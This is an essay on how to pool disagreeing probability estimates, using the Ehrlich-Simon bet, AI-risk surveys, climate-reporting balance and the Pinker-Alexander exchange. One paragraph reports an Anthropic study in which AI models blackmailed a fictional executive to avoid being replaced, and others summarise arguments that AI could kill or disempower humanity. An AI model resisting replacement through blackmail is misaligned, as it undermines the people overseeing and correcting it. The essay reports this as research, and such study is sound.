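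Agreement between two people can't justify a probability higher than any of the possibilities they are considering would give. Suppose they know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three, and both put the chance of heads at 60%. Multiplying their odds would give 69%, but even the biased coin has only a 67% chance of landing heads. Easwaran and colleagues instead combine the two people's opinions about which coin it is, and get 63%.

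*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use the multiplying rule to resolve disagreements between experts. In public disputes, readers usually lack the information to do this, because experts seldom say what probabilities they started with or how much of their evidence they share. Without knowing that, a reader can't tell whether to average two stated probabilities or choose one well above or below both.

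### Ehrlich, Simon and five metals

The dispute over population and resources is a useful test because its forecasts are old enough to check. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency measures. The economist Julian Simon thought that more people would bring more ingenuity, which would keep making resources more plentiful.

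In 1980 they bet on it. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, notionally buying $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

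Ehrlich would have won his bet with Simon in 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008, with an average return of 12.8%, according to Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or skill?* (2010). He would also have won in 59.5% of the 84 periods lasting 25 years. Simon's actual win, which his admirers often treat as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem, came in one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich. The investor Paul Kedrosky ran a similar exercise, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), in which Simon won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of the ten starting in the 1990s.

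These reruns show that Simon was lucky in his decade, but they don't show that Ehrlich was right. The 99 periods overlap heavily, and 109 years contain fewer than eleven separate decades. Ehrlich's winning 61.6% of the periods is like winning about seven tosses out of eleven, which a fair coin would match or beat 27% of the time. The data also end in 2008, after a steep rise in prices. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Simon would have won a single bet covering the whole twentieth century. The basket's price seems to have had no strong trend in either direction.

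According to Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again*, the economist Alex Tabarrok objected that Kedrosky's rerun missed the whole point. There is good reason to agree with him, because Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation, and a real return of 12.8% over ten years is not what we would expect if civilisation were running out of resources.

The truth about long-run metal prices may have been between Ehrlich's and Simon's forecasts, since Ehrlich expected a rise, Simon expected a fall, and the price of the basket went up and down. But in the decade they bet on, the basket lost 58% of its value, so the midpoint between a rise and a fall would have been a poor forecast. On famine, the truth was very close to Simon's position. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. Averaging a few million deaths and 200 million would have given an estimate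 of about 100 million, which was too high by a factor of twenty or more.

Simon exaggerated too. In *Scarcity or Abundance?* (1994), a debate with the environmentalist Norman Myers, he wrote that people already had the technology to supply an ever-growing population for the next seven billion years. Even at 1% growth a year, people would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within 20,000 years. The historian Paul Sabin, in *The Bet* (2013), faults both men, Ehrlich for predicting disasters that didn't come and Simon for making too little of environmental problems. Sabin has a strong case, but two exaggerations can bracket the truth only if they are about the same quantity. Ehrlich's worst error was about famine in the 1970s, and Simon's was about growth in the very distant future.

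Simon might well have lost a different bet. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered him a set of wagers on environmental trends. They predicted, among other things, that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994 and that there would be less fertile cropland per person. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. The later years were warmer, and according to a later scoring quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would also have won the cropland wager, since the population had grown. But food per person can rise while cropland per person falls, if yields rise fast enough, so both sides could claim to have been right.

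The metals bet is even weaker evidence about tail risks. Kiel and colleagues point out that prices respond to business cycles, cartels, political upheaval and speculation as well as scarcity. A catastrophe could even have made Ehrlich lose, because famine or economic collapse would have reduced demand for tungsten. And many of the things people worried about losing, such as a stable climate, had no market price.

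We also learn little about the risk of rare disasters from a single decade. Suppose that in 1980 one person put the chance of a global collapse at 5% per decade, another put it at 0.1%, and a bystander thought each equally likely to be right. After ten years without a collapse, the bystander should still be 49% confident in the first person. It would take more than four centuries without a collapse to bring that down to 10%. If the first person had instead put the chance at 90%, one quiet decade would have reduced the bystander's confidence in them from 50% to 9%. Ehrlich's forecast of famine was similarly confident, so its failure is strong evidence against his view, but almost no evidence against the view that a collapse was unlikely but possible.

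### Conditions for trusting the midpoint

The midpoint between two estimates deserves more trust the more of these conditions hold:

- Both people are estimating the same quantity, over the same period.
- The quantity can take a middle value. A river can rise four metres, but a dam either bursts or doesn't.
- Their past forecasts have been about equally accurate, or nobody can tell whose were better.
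- They are likely to err in opposite directions and by similar amounts. If one is likely to miss by three times as much as the other, the better estimate is a safer choice than the midpoint.
- If the estimates are probabilities, the two people have seen much the same evidence and differ in how they read it. If their evidence is independent, it should be pooled instead, from a stated starting point.
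- Both are giving their honest best guess, not exaggerating to drag the midpoint their way.
- Whoever is averaging can't examine the evidence directly. Someone who has the gauge readings should use them.

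## Which middle? Combining very different probabilities

Even when two people meet all those conditions, a bystander may not know where the middle is, because the midpoint of two probabilities depends on the scale used. The choice of scale hardly matters when the probabilities are close together. The midpoint of 45% and 55% is about 50% on any sensible scale. But estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of hundreds, and then the choice of scale can change the midpoint severalfold.

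### Ten percent or two

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project in which opponents try to work out why they disagree. It deliberately recruited 22 people with very different views on AI and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mainly *superforecasters* (people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions), put it at 0.12%.

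The familiar midpoint is the arithmetic mean, (0.12% + 20%) ÷ 2, or about 10%. The main alternative is the *geometric mean of the odds*, which takes three steps:

1. Turn each probability into odds. The sceptics' odds are 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the concerned group's are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.
2. Multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives about 0.0173.
3. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 is about 1.7%.

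The pooled odds are halfway between the two groups' odds in terms of ratios, at about 14 times the sceptics' odds and about one-fourteenth of the concerned group's.

The rule uses odds because multiplying the probabilities themselves gives inconsistent answers. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 99%. The square root of the product is about 1%. Doing the same with their chances of survival, 99.99% and 1%, gives 10%. The chances of catastrophe and survival would then add up to 11% instead of 100%.

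| Two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% and 20% | 10% | 0.17% |
| 0.01% and 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% and 99.9% | 50% | 24% |

The arithmetic mean of two probability estimates is always at least half the higher one, however low the sceptic's estimate is. In the second row, the sceptic's estimate is a hundred times lower than in the first, but the arithmetic mean hardly changes. The geometric mean falls to a tenth of its value in the first row, and it would be zero if the sceptic's estimate were zero.

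The geometric mean of odds is just as sensitive to small differences near 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9% and Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%. Changing Yampolskiy's estimate from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it raises the probability given by the geometric mean of odds from 9% to 24%. Probably no one knows enough about AI to tell 99% from 99.9%.

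### When each rule is right

The arithmetic mean is right when one of two models is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose two contractors each built half the dams in a country, and the records of who built which have been lost. 20% of the first contractor's dams fail, and 0.12% of the second's. Out of 10,000 dams, 1,000 of the first contractor's and 6 of the second's will fail, so a randomly chosen dam has a 10.06% chance of failing. An insurer who set premiums using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7%, would collect about a sixth of the money needed to cover its claims.

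*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the arithmetic mean when someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

The geometric mean fits better when both people have seen much the same evidence and each has misread it somewhat. It gave about 25% for the cracked and leaking dam when each engineer's opinion got half weight. Conveniently, it also gives the same answer whether the two opinions are pooled before or after new evidence comes in.

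Suppose both groups agree that a new experimental result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each group should then multiply its odds of a catastrophe by four.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 31% | 6.5% |
| Update first, then pool | 25% | 6.5% |

The arithmetic mean gives two answers because the two groups' weights stayed equal after the result came in. The concerned group had thought that result about 1.6 times as likely as the sceptics did, so they have earned more trust. Raising their share of the weight from 50% to 61% turns the 25% into 31%, and the discrepancy disappears. The arithmetic mean is therefore coherent as long as anyone who uses it keeps adjusting how much they trust each side.

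The geometric mean has also tended to beat the plain average on sites such as Metaculus, where many people forecast the same events. This is some reason to use it by default. But most questions on those sites resolve within a few years, and the forecasters see much of the same news. The geometric mean's record there is weaker evidence for using it to combine the estimates of two small groups that differ by a factor of 170 on a question about 2100.

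For AI risk, the arithmetic mean seems to fit most bystanders' situation better. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale, so the dispute resembles the one over who built the dam. The weights needn't be equal. A bystander who gives the concerned group only a one-in-ten chance of having the right model should still put the risk at about 2.1% (10% × 20% + 90% × 0.12%), which is above the geometric midpoint even though the bystander strongly favours the sceptics.

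The median is another kind of middle. With only two people it is the same as the arithmetic mean, but in a large group a few extreme answers have little effect on it. It can also hide a large minority. If 60 experts say 1% and 40 say 50%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to 6%, and the arithmetic mean is 21%. The median would still be 1% if all 40 worried experts raised their estimates to 99%. It is a good description of what a typical expert thinks, but a poor measure of a tail risk if the minority might be right.

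### What the surveys find

The median and mean of researchers' estimates can differ widely. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Someone reporting the "average" researcher's view could use either number, although the mean is more than three times the median.

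A later survey found more worry. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that Grace and her co-authors surveyed 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in 2024, and that over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The median must therefore have been at least 10%.

Opinion may have changed much less than this apparent doubling in a year suggests. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question. People also tend to answer in round numbers. If many say 5% and many say 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

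Who answers matters even more than how someone averages the answers. In the Harvard study, people attending a public event on AI risk answered a similar question, and their mean before the event was 50.5%. They were presumably more worried than most people, and their question differed slightly because it asked about "unimpeded" development. But a moderate who aimed for the middle of that group would be at about 50%, compared with 5% for the middle of the 2023 survey.

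The newest expert panels mostly ask about disasters smaller than extinction. MIT Sloan reports that experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. "Catastrophe" here meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction risk. The researchers also warn against combining the 24 probabilities into one, because the categories overlap.

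The figures appear to come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. Only nine worked at leading AI companies, so the results are hard to dismiss as industry hype. But nearly all had spent at least two years working on AI risk, and people seldom choose that work if they think the risks are trivial.

Individual estimates in the news are even harder to combine. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

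These are answers to three different questions. If Marcus Williams thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%. Averaging the three figures would not give the probability of any particular event.

### How the forecasters did

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely moved either side.

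By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. This is a fair argument for giving them equal weight.

On AI, however, the superforecasters had been too cautious. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. If a rival forecaster had given it 10%, someone who had trusted both equally should then have trusted the rival about four times as much (10 ÷ 2.3), based on this question alone.

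Anyone who makes dozens of forecasts will occasionally see a 2.3% event happen, so one miss could have been bad luck, but this one fits a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

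The tournament's forecasters were sometimes too optimistic about technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and specialists' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Because both forecasts were too low, their midpoint of $4 was less accurate than the superforecasters' own figure.

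Superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to give them less weight on how fast AI will advance. It is a weaker reason to discount their estimates of existential risk, because that risk also depends on whether people can control what they build. Ada and Ben would both have predicted the gold medal, but Ada puts the risk of losing control at 9% and Ben puts it at 81%.

### A midpoint more alarming than the moderates

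People who place the truth between the most outspoken views on AI rarely work out what probability that implies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. The arithmetic midpoint between 95% and LeCun's 0.01% is about 48%. Someone with that estimate would be far more worried than the typical researcher in any of the surveys by Grace and her co-authors, and very few self-described moderates seem to believe the probability is anywhere near that high.

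A moderate can fairly reply that nobody sensible would average those two numbers that way. The geometric mean of the odds is about 4%, close to the 2023 median of 5%, which may be much nearer to what moderates have in mind. But a 4% chance of extinction is still a very large risk, equivalent to 320 million expected deaths with eight billion people alive. The two midpoints from the adversarial collaboration, 10% and 1.7%, would mean about 800 million and 140 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

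Frazier's pilot schemes, expiry dates and mandatory reviews sit in the middle of the range of policies people advocate. They would be a very relaxed response to any of these probabilities, unless stronger measures wouldn't help. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Even someone who puts the risk at only 1.7% could hardly call this request extreme.

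### Are the numbers too soft to average?

Many people will object, with some reason, that this arithmetic gives guesses a precision they don't deserve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while Alexander quotes him as saying 10–50%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one of Grace's surveys and regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged baseless speculation without specifying how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of or when. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

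Asking a different question can also give a very different picture. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The survey found little sign that they were preoccupied with extinction. This is useful evidence about what researchers think about, but it can't replace a probability, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry most about disinformation, which is already here.

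The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and objects to such probabilities altogether. His objection is about the evidence behind them, but if that evidence is too weak to justify averaging the estimates, it is also too weak to show that the truth lies halfway between them. A moderate who uses the two camps' estimates to locate the middle can't then dismiss them as meaningless when the middle turns out to be 10%.

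Uncertainty about a probability does not make the risk small. Suppose someone finds 0.1%, 1% and 20% equally plausible as the chance of a catastrophe. For any decision that depends on that chance, they should act as if it were about 7%, the average of the three. This is well above the middle figure of 1% because the 20% figure might be right.

Better questions can make the probabilities more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed forecasters in May and June 2026, asked them to consider specific scenarios for AI progress. This partly separates disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be. It also asked about smaller harms, such as losses from cybercrime, because those forecasts can be tested before 2100.

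Until the estimates improve, pooling is most useful for testing whether a decision depends on the averaging method. If the decision is the same at 1.7% and at 10%, the dispute over averaging doesn't need to be resolved. If it differs, anyone who recommends the middle should say which middle they mean and why.

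## Is the evidence on the two sides equal?

Giving two camps equal weight in any kind of average assumes that their evidence is about equally good. Climate change is the case where researchers have most closely studied what happens when reporters wrongly assume this.

### Balance in climate reporting

For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found 3,543 articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They drew a random sample of 636 and sorted the news stories in it by how they treated the claim that humans were contributing to the warming. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to that claim and to the view that natural variation could explain all of the warming. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human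 contribution, and another 6% stressed doubts about it.

Not all of the 53% were misleading. In 1990 the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, still thought it might take a decade or more to detect the human effect unequivocally, so an even-handed story in 1989 was a fair summary of the science. That was no longer true by 2002, because the panel had concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the previous 50 years' warming.

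Coverage then changed quickly. In *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), Maxwell Boykoff found that balanced stories fell from about 37% of US newspaper coverage in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, coded 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in five countries published between 2005 and 2019. They judged that 90% represented the human role accurately, though several conservative papers did noticeably worse. The 53% figure is about twenty years out of date as a description of today's press.

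Contrarians have stayed more visible outside the established newspapers than in them. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 prominent climate scientists across roughly 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles overall, but the two groups appeared about equally often in 30 mainstream outlets. Mentions can also be critical, and Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) found in *Beyond False Balance* that journalists who quoted contrarians often did so to dismiss them.

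Experiments suggest that balanced stories change what readers believe. Derek Koehler (2016) told every participant how many members of a panel of economists had taken each side on several policy questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, which added no information about how many experts held each view. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts, and they distinguished less clearly between questions on which the panel was nearly unanimous and questions that divided it. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

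In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp report three experiments with texts that presented two views of climate change as equally credible. The texts made readers underestimate how much scientists agree. A weight-of-evidence statement (a statement of which view most experts hold and why) reduced this effect.

The two results are compatible. All of Koehler's participants had the count of expert opinion and the comments still misled them, so he measured the distortion that remains once people know the consensus. Imundo and Rapp measured how much it helps to tell people the consensus. A reporter who quotes both sides should therefore say how the evidence divides, without expecting this to undo the effect completely. Neither study shows how long the distortion lasts in people who go on reading other news.

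### How accurate reports can mislead

A reporter can mislead readers without publishing anything false. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (2022), the philosophers Aydin Mohseni, Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall model a public that learns about science only through journalists. Scientists produce results, journalists choose which ones to report, and readers update their beliefs as if the selection were typical.

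A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a new road embankment will raise the river town's floods by one metre, and engineers have done hundreds of studies of its effect. Their results are normally distributed around the true figure with a standard deviation of one metre, so 84% find that the embankment raises the floods and 16% find that it lowers them. Each week the local reporter accurately describes one study of each kind.

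The studies that find a rise average 1.29 metres, and those that find a fall average 0.53 metres. A reader who takes the coverage as typical will therefore estimate a rise of about 0.38 metres, which is (1.29 − 0.53) ÷ 2. Reading more reports makes this reader more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

The coverage is more misleading if the reporter balances it around what the public already believes. Suppose townspeople think the embankment will lower floods by a metre, and the reporter gives equal space to studies that show a larger fall and studies that show a smaller fall or a rise. Only about 2% of the studies show a larger fall, but they get half the coverage. The average reported result is now a fall of 0.16 metres, so the coverage suggests that the embankment will slightly reduce flooding.

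Mohseni and his co-authors find in simulations that errors in public belief can feed back into reporting in roughly this way, and that fairness rules can also polarise readers who give more weight to results they already agree with. The model can't show how often this happens, and it assumes that readers don't correct for the reporter's selection. Someone who knew that the reporter always picked one study of each kind would learn nothing from the equal numbers. Koehler's experiment suggests that the assumption is roughly right, since his participants had all the information they needed to correct for the paired comments but didn't fully do so.

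### Rare catastrophes leave few data

Climate reporters could have used a very large body of measurements to check whether their balanced coverage matched the evidence. For a rare catastrophe, neither optimists nor pessimists have a nearly complete record, so it is much harder to say whose evidence is better.

The dispute over whether war is declining is a good example. Steven Pinker has argued that violence has fallen over the long run and that the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Why is Pinker demonized?* (2019), the statistician Nassim Taleb accuses him of "unstatistical reasoning", because deaths in war have a fat tail and one nuclear war could wipe out the gains. Aaron Clauset (2018) examined interstate wars since 1823 and found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it statistically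 from a lucky run. The record of wars therefore can't yet settle whether the world has become safer. Pinker has replied that he was describing a decline, not promising that it would last.

Extinction adds another problem, because people can only look back on a history in which it hasn't happened. If the worst floods would destroy a town, its records won't include one, however common such floods are. Its engineers could study other towns along the river, but we have no second humanity to study. Philosophers disagree about how much our survival should reassure us.

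There can be good evidence about whether an unprecedented catastrophe will happen. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk, recalls that before the first atomic bomb test, physicists wondered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and the reaction might have sustained itself. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Taking a midpoint between their answer and the view of anyone who was still afraid would not have improved the estimate. There is no comparable theory for calculating whether people would keep control of a superintelligent AI.

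Even good physics sometimes fails. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had treated one isotope of lithium as inert and it wasn't. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking such mistakes into account:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

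Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but the argument has only a 50% chance of being sound and the risk is 2% if it is unsound, the overall risk is about 50%. Extreme probabilities in either direction require great confidence in the reasoning behind them, and few people have good grounds for that confidence about AI.

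### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Some people conclude from the lack of evidence that there is little to worry about. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He considered every specific future, including extinction, a distant possibility, and thought people who argue at length about the danger convince themselves that the future is more predictable than it is.

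Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that it is a fallacy to infer from complete uncertainty about a situation that it will be fine. The conclusion requires disaster to be unlikely, and complete uncertainty can't show that. If astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that reassuring.

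Cowen's essay also contained better arguments. He pointed out that nobody foresaw the consequences of the printing press either, and few of us would wish it away. This argument rests on experience rather than ignorance, because earlier technologies were also unpredictable and mostly turned out well. Its strength depends on whether AI resembles the printing press in the relevant ways, which people can debate with evidence.

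The opposite fallacy, going from "we cannot know" to "assume the worst", fails for the same reason. Someone with no idea whether AI will kill everyone might put the chance at 50% because there are two possibilities. If they instead divided the future into extinction, a lesser catastrophe, stagnation, ordinary progress and utopia, the same reasoning would put extinction at 20%. It is consistent to take precautions against something one considers unlikely, but that is a decision about consequences and doesn't make the outcome more probable.

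The most alarmed writers usually argue from specific claims about how AI works, not from ignorance. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of MIRI, a research institute that has warned about superintelligence for many years. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Any of these claims may be false, but each needs its own answer.

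### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Pinker and Alexander argued about these questions in public from September to November 2026. Their exchange is a hard case for the symmetric-extremes framing because both men are well informed and the evidence doesn't favour either of them on every point.

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that staged debates "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy" and reward zingers, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. He accepted that AI has real dangers but maintained that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. In October, Alexander (2026) answered his arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker replied at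 much greater length in November.

Alexander and Pinker are closer than this sounds. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. They don't fully agree about bans, though, because she also reports that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research doesn't succeed. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three, so Alexander thinks we will probably survive.

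**Will AI keep getting more capable?** Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that his case requires only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still.

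Here the track records are very unequal. Alexander lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 on which Pinker doubted that AI would improve much. In a 2022 dispute, Alexander expected larger language models to stop failing at simple problems, such as counting trophies on a table, and Pinker didn't. GPT-4 solved such problems easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AIs couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Taking the midpoint between their views on this question gives a failed forecast the same weight as a successful one.

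These failures don't disprove Pinker's theory of intelligence. Alexander argues that mental abilities are correlated in people, in other animals and across generations of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. But successive AI models differ in size, training data and much else, so many skills would improve together even if no single faculty were behind them, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. This may not matter much to the dispute about danger, because a machine that is better than people at nearly everything is a concern whether it has one general ability or many separate ones.

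Alexander also says that progress will eventually level off, but that nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen just short of the human level. That is a good reply to anyone who is confident that it will, but not knowing where progress will level off doesn't show that it will do so far above the human level. Better evidence is that AI already outperforms the best people at some demanding tasks, and that no known law of physics makes the human brain a limit.

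Pinker holds Alexander's own forecasts against him. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, which gave 2027 as the "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and when Pinker wrote, that year was about six weeks away. But 2027 is when extremely capable AI arrives in the scenario, and AI doesn't kill nearly everyone until mid-2030. The median forecasts behind the scenario were also later than 2027, as Pinker acknowledges. If 2027 and the next few years pass without superintelligence, that will fairly count against the forecast, but it is too early to count it now.

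**Would such an AI kill us?** Neither man has a track record that counts for much on this question. In the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) and Pinker discuss whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Evolution gave people and other animals drives to survive and dominate, but engineers don't have to build those drives into a machine. Robbins reports that Pinker also sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard. Alexander, however, expects people to hand over the power willingly. Pinker's point about chips is a strong argument against an AI suddenly turning on us next year, but it is weaker if the AI has already run the factories for a decade.

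Laboratory experiments give the worried side some support. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic let AI models handle the email of a fictional company. The models learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Many models blackmailed him, and one, Claude Opus 4, did so in 96% of trials in one version of the experiment. So an AI can work against the people in charge of it even if no one built in a drive to survive. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and blackmail in a contrived test is far from proof that an AI would exterminate humanity.

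Pinker's best evidence is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a reply to an earlier round of his criticism, objects that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every new warning. If people have confidently predicted humanity's end 50 times, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of about a 2% chance (1 in 52) that the next such prediction is right. The rule adds one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary wrong one to the record. This is a good reason to distrust someone who says 95%, but most people would still want someone to look into a 2% risk.

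Pinker also accuses people who worry about AI of piling "one dubious assumption after another", in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Long chains of assumptions deserve suspicion, but doubting every step is not enough to make the conclusion negligible. If someone gives each of the four claims from Bensinger and colleagues a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has about a 6% chance. To bring it down to 0.1%, they would have to give each claim only about 18%.

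### Moods with decimal points

According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Other critics made the same objection that autumn. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that there are no data behind such figures and that putting a number on a wild claim makes it sound scientific. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that people who find the question too complicated make up a number.

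Much of this is true. We have no data on how often civilisations survive building superintelligence, and a figure from a senior researcher at an AI company sounds like a measurement even when it is only a judgment. People who repeat such figures can easily distort them. Shendruk herself quotes an Anthropic researcher's estimate for "the next decade", then restates it as the chance of extinction by 2030, a far more alarming claim.

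Published estimates can also include an adjustment for other people's opinions. Geoffrey Hinton has explained that his own estimate is more than 50%, the figure Bensinger and colleagues quote, and that he gives 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of people who are less worried. Averaging his lower figure with a sceptic's therefore counts the sceptics' views twice.

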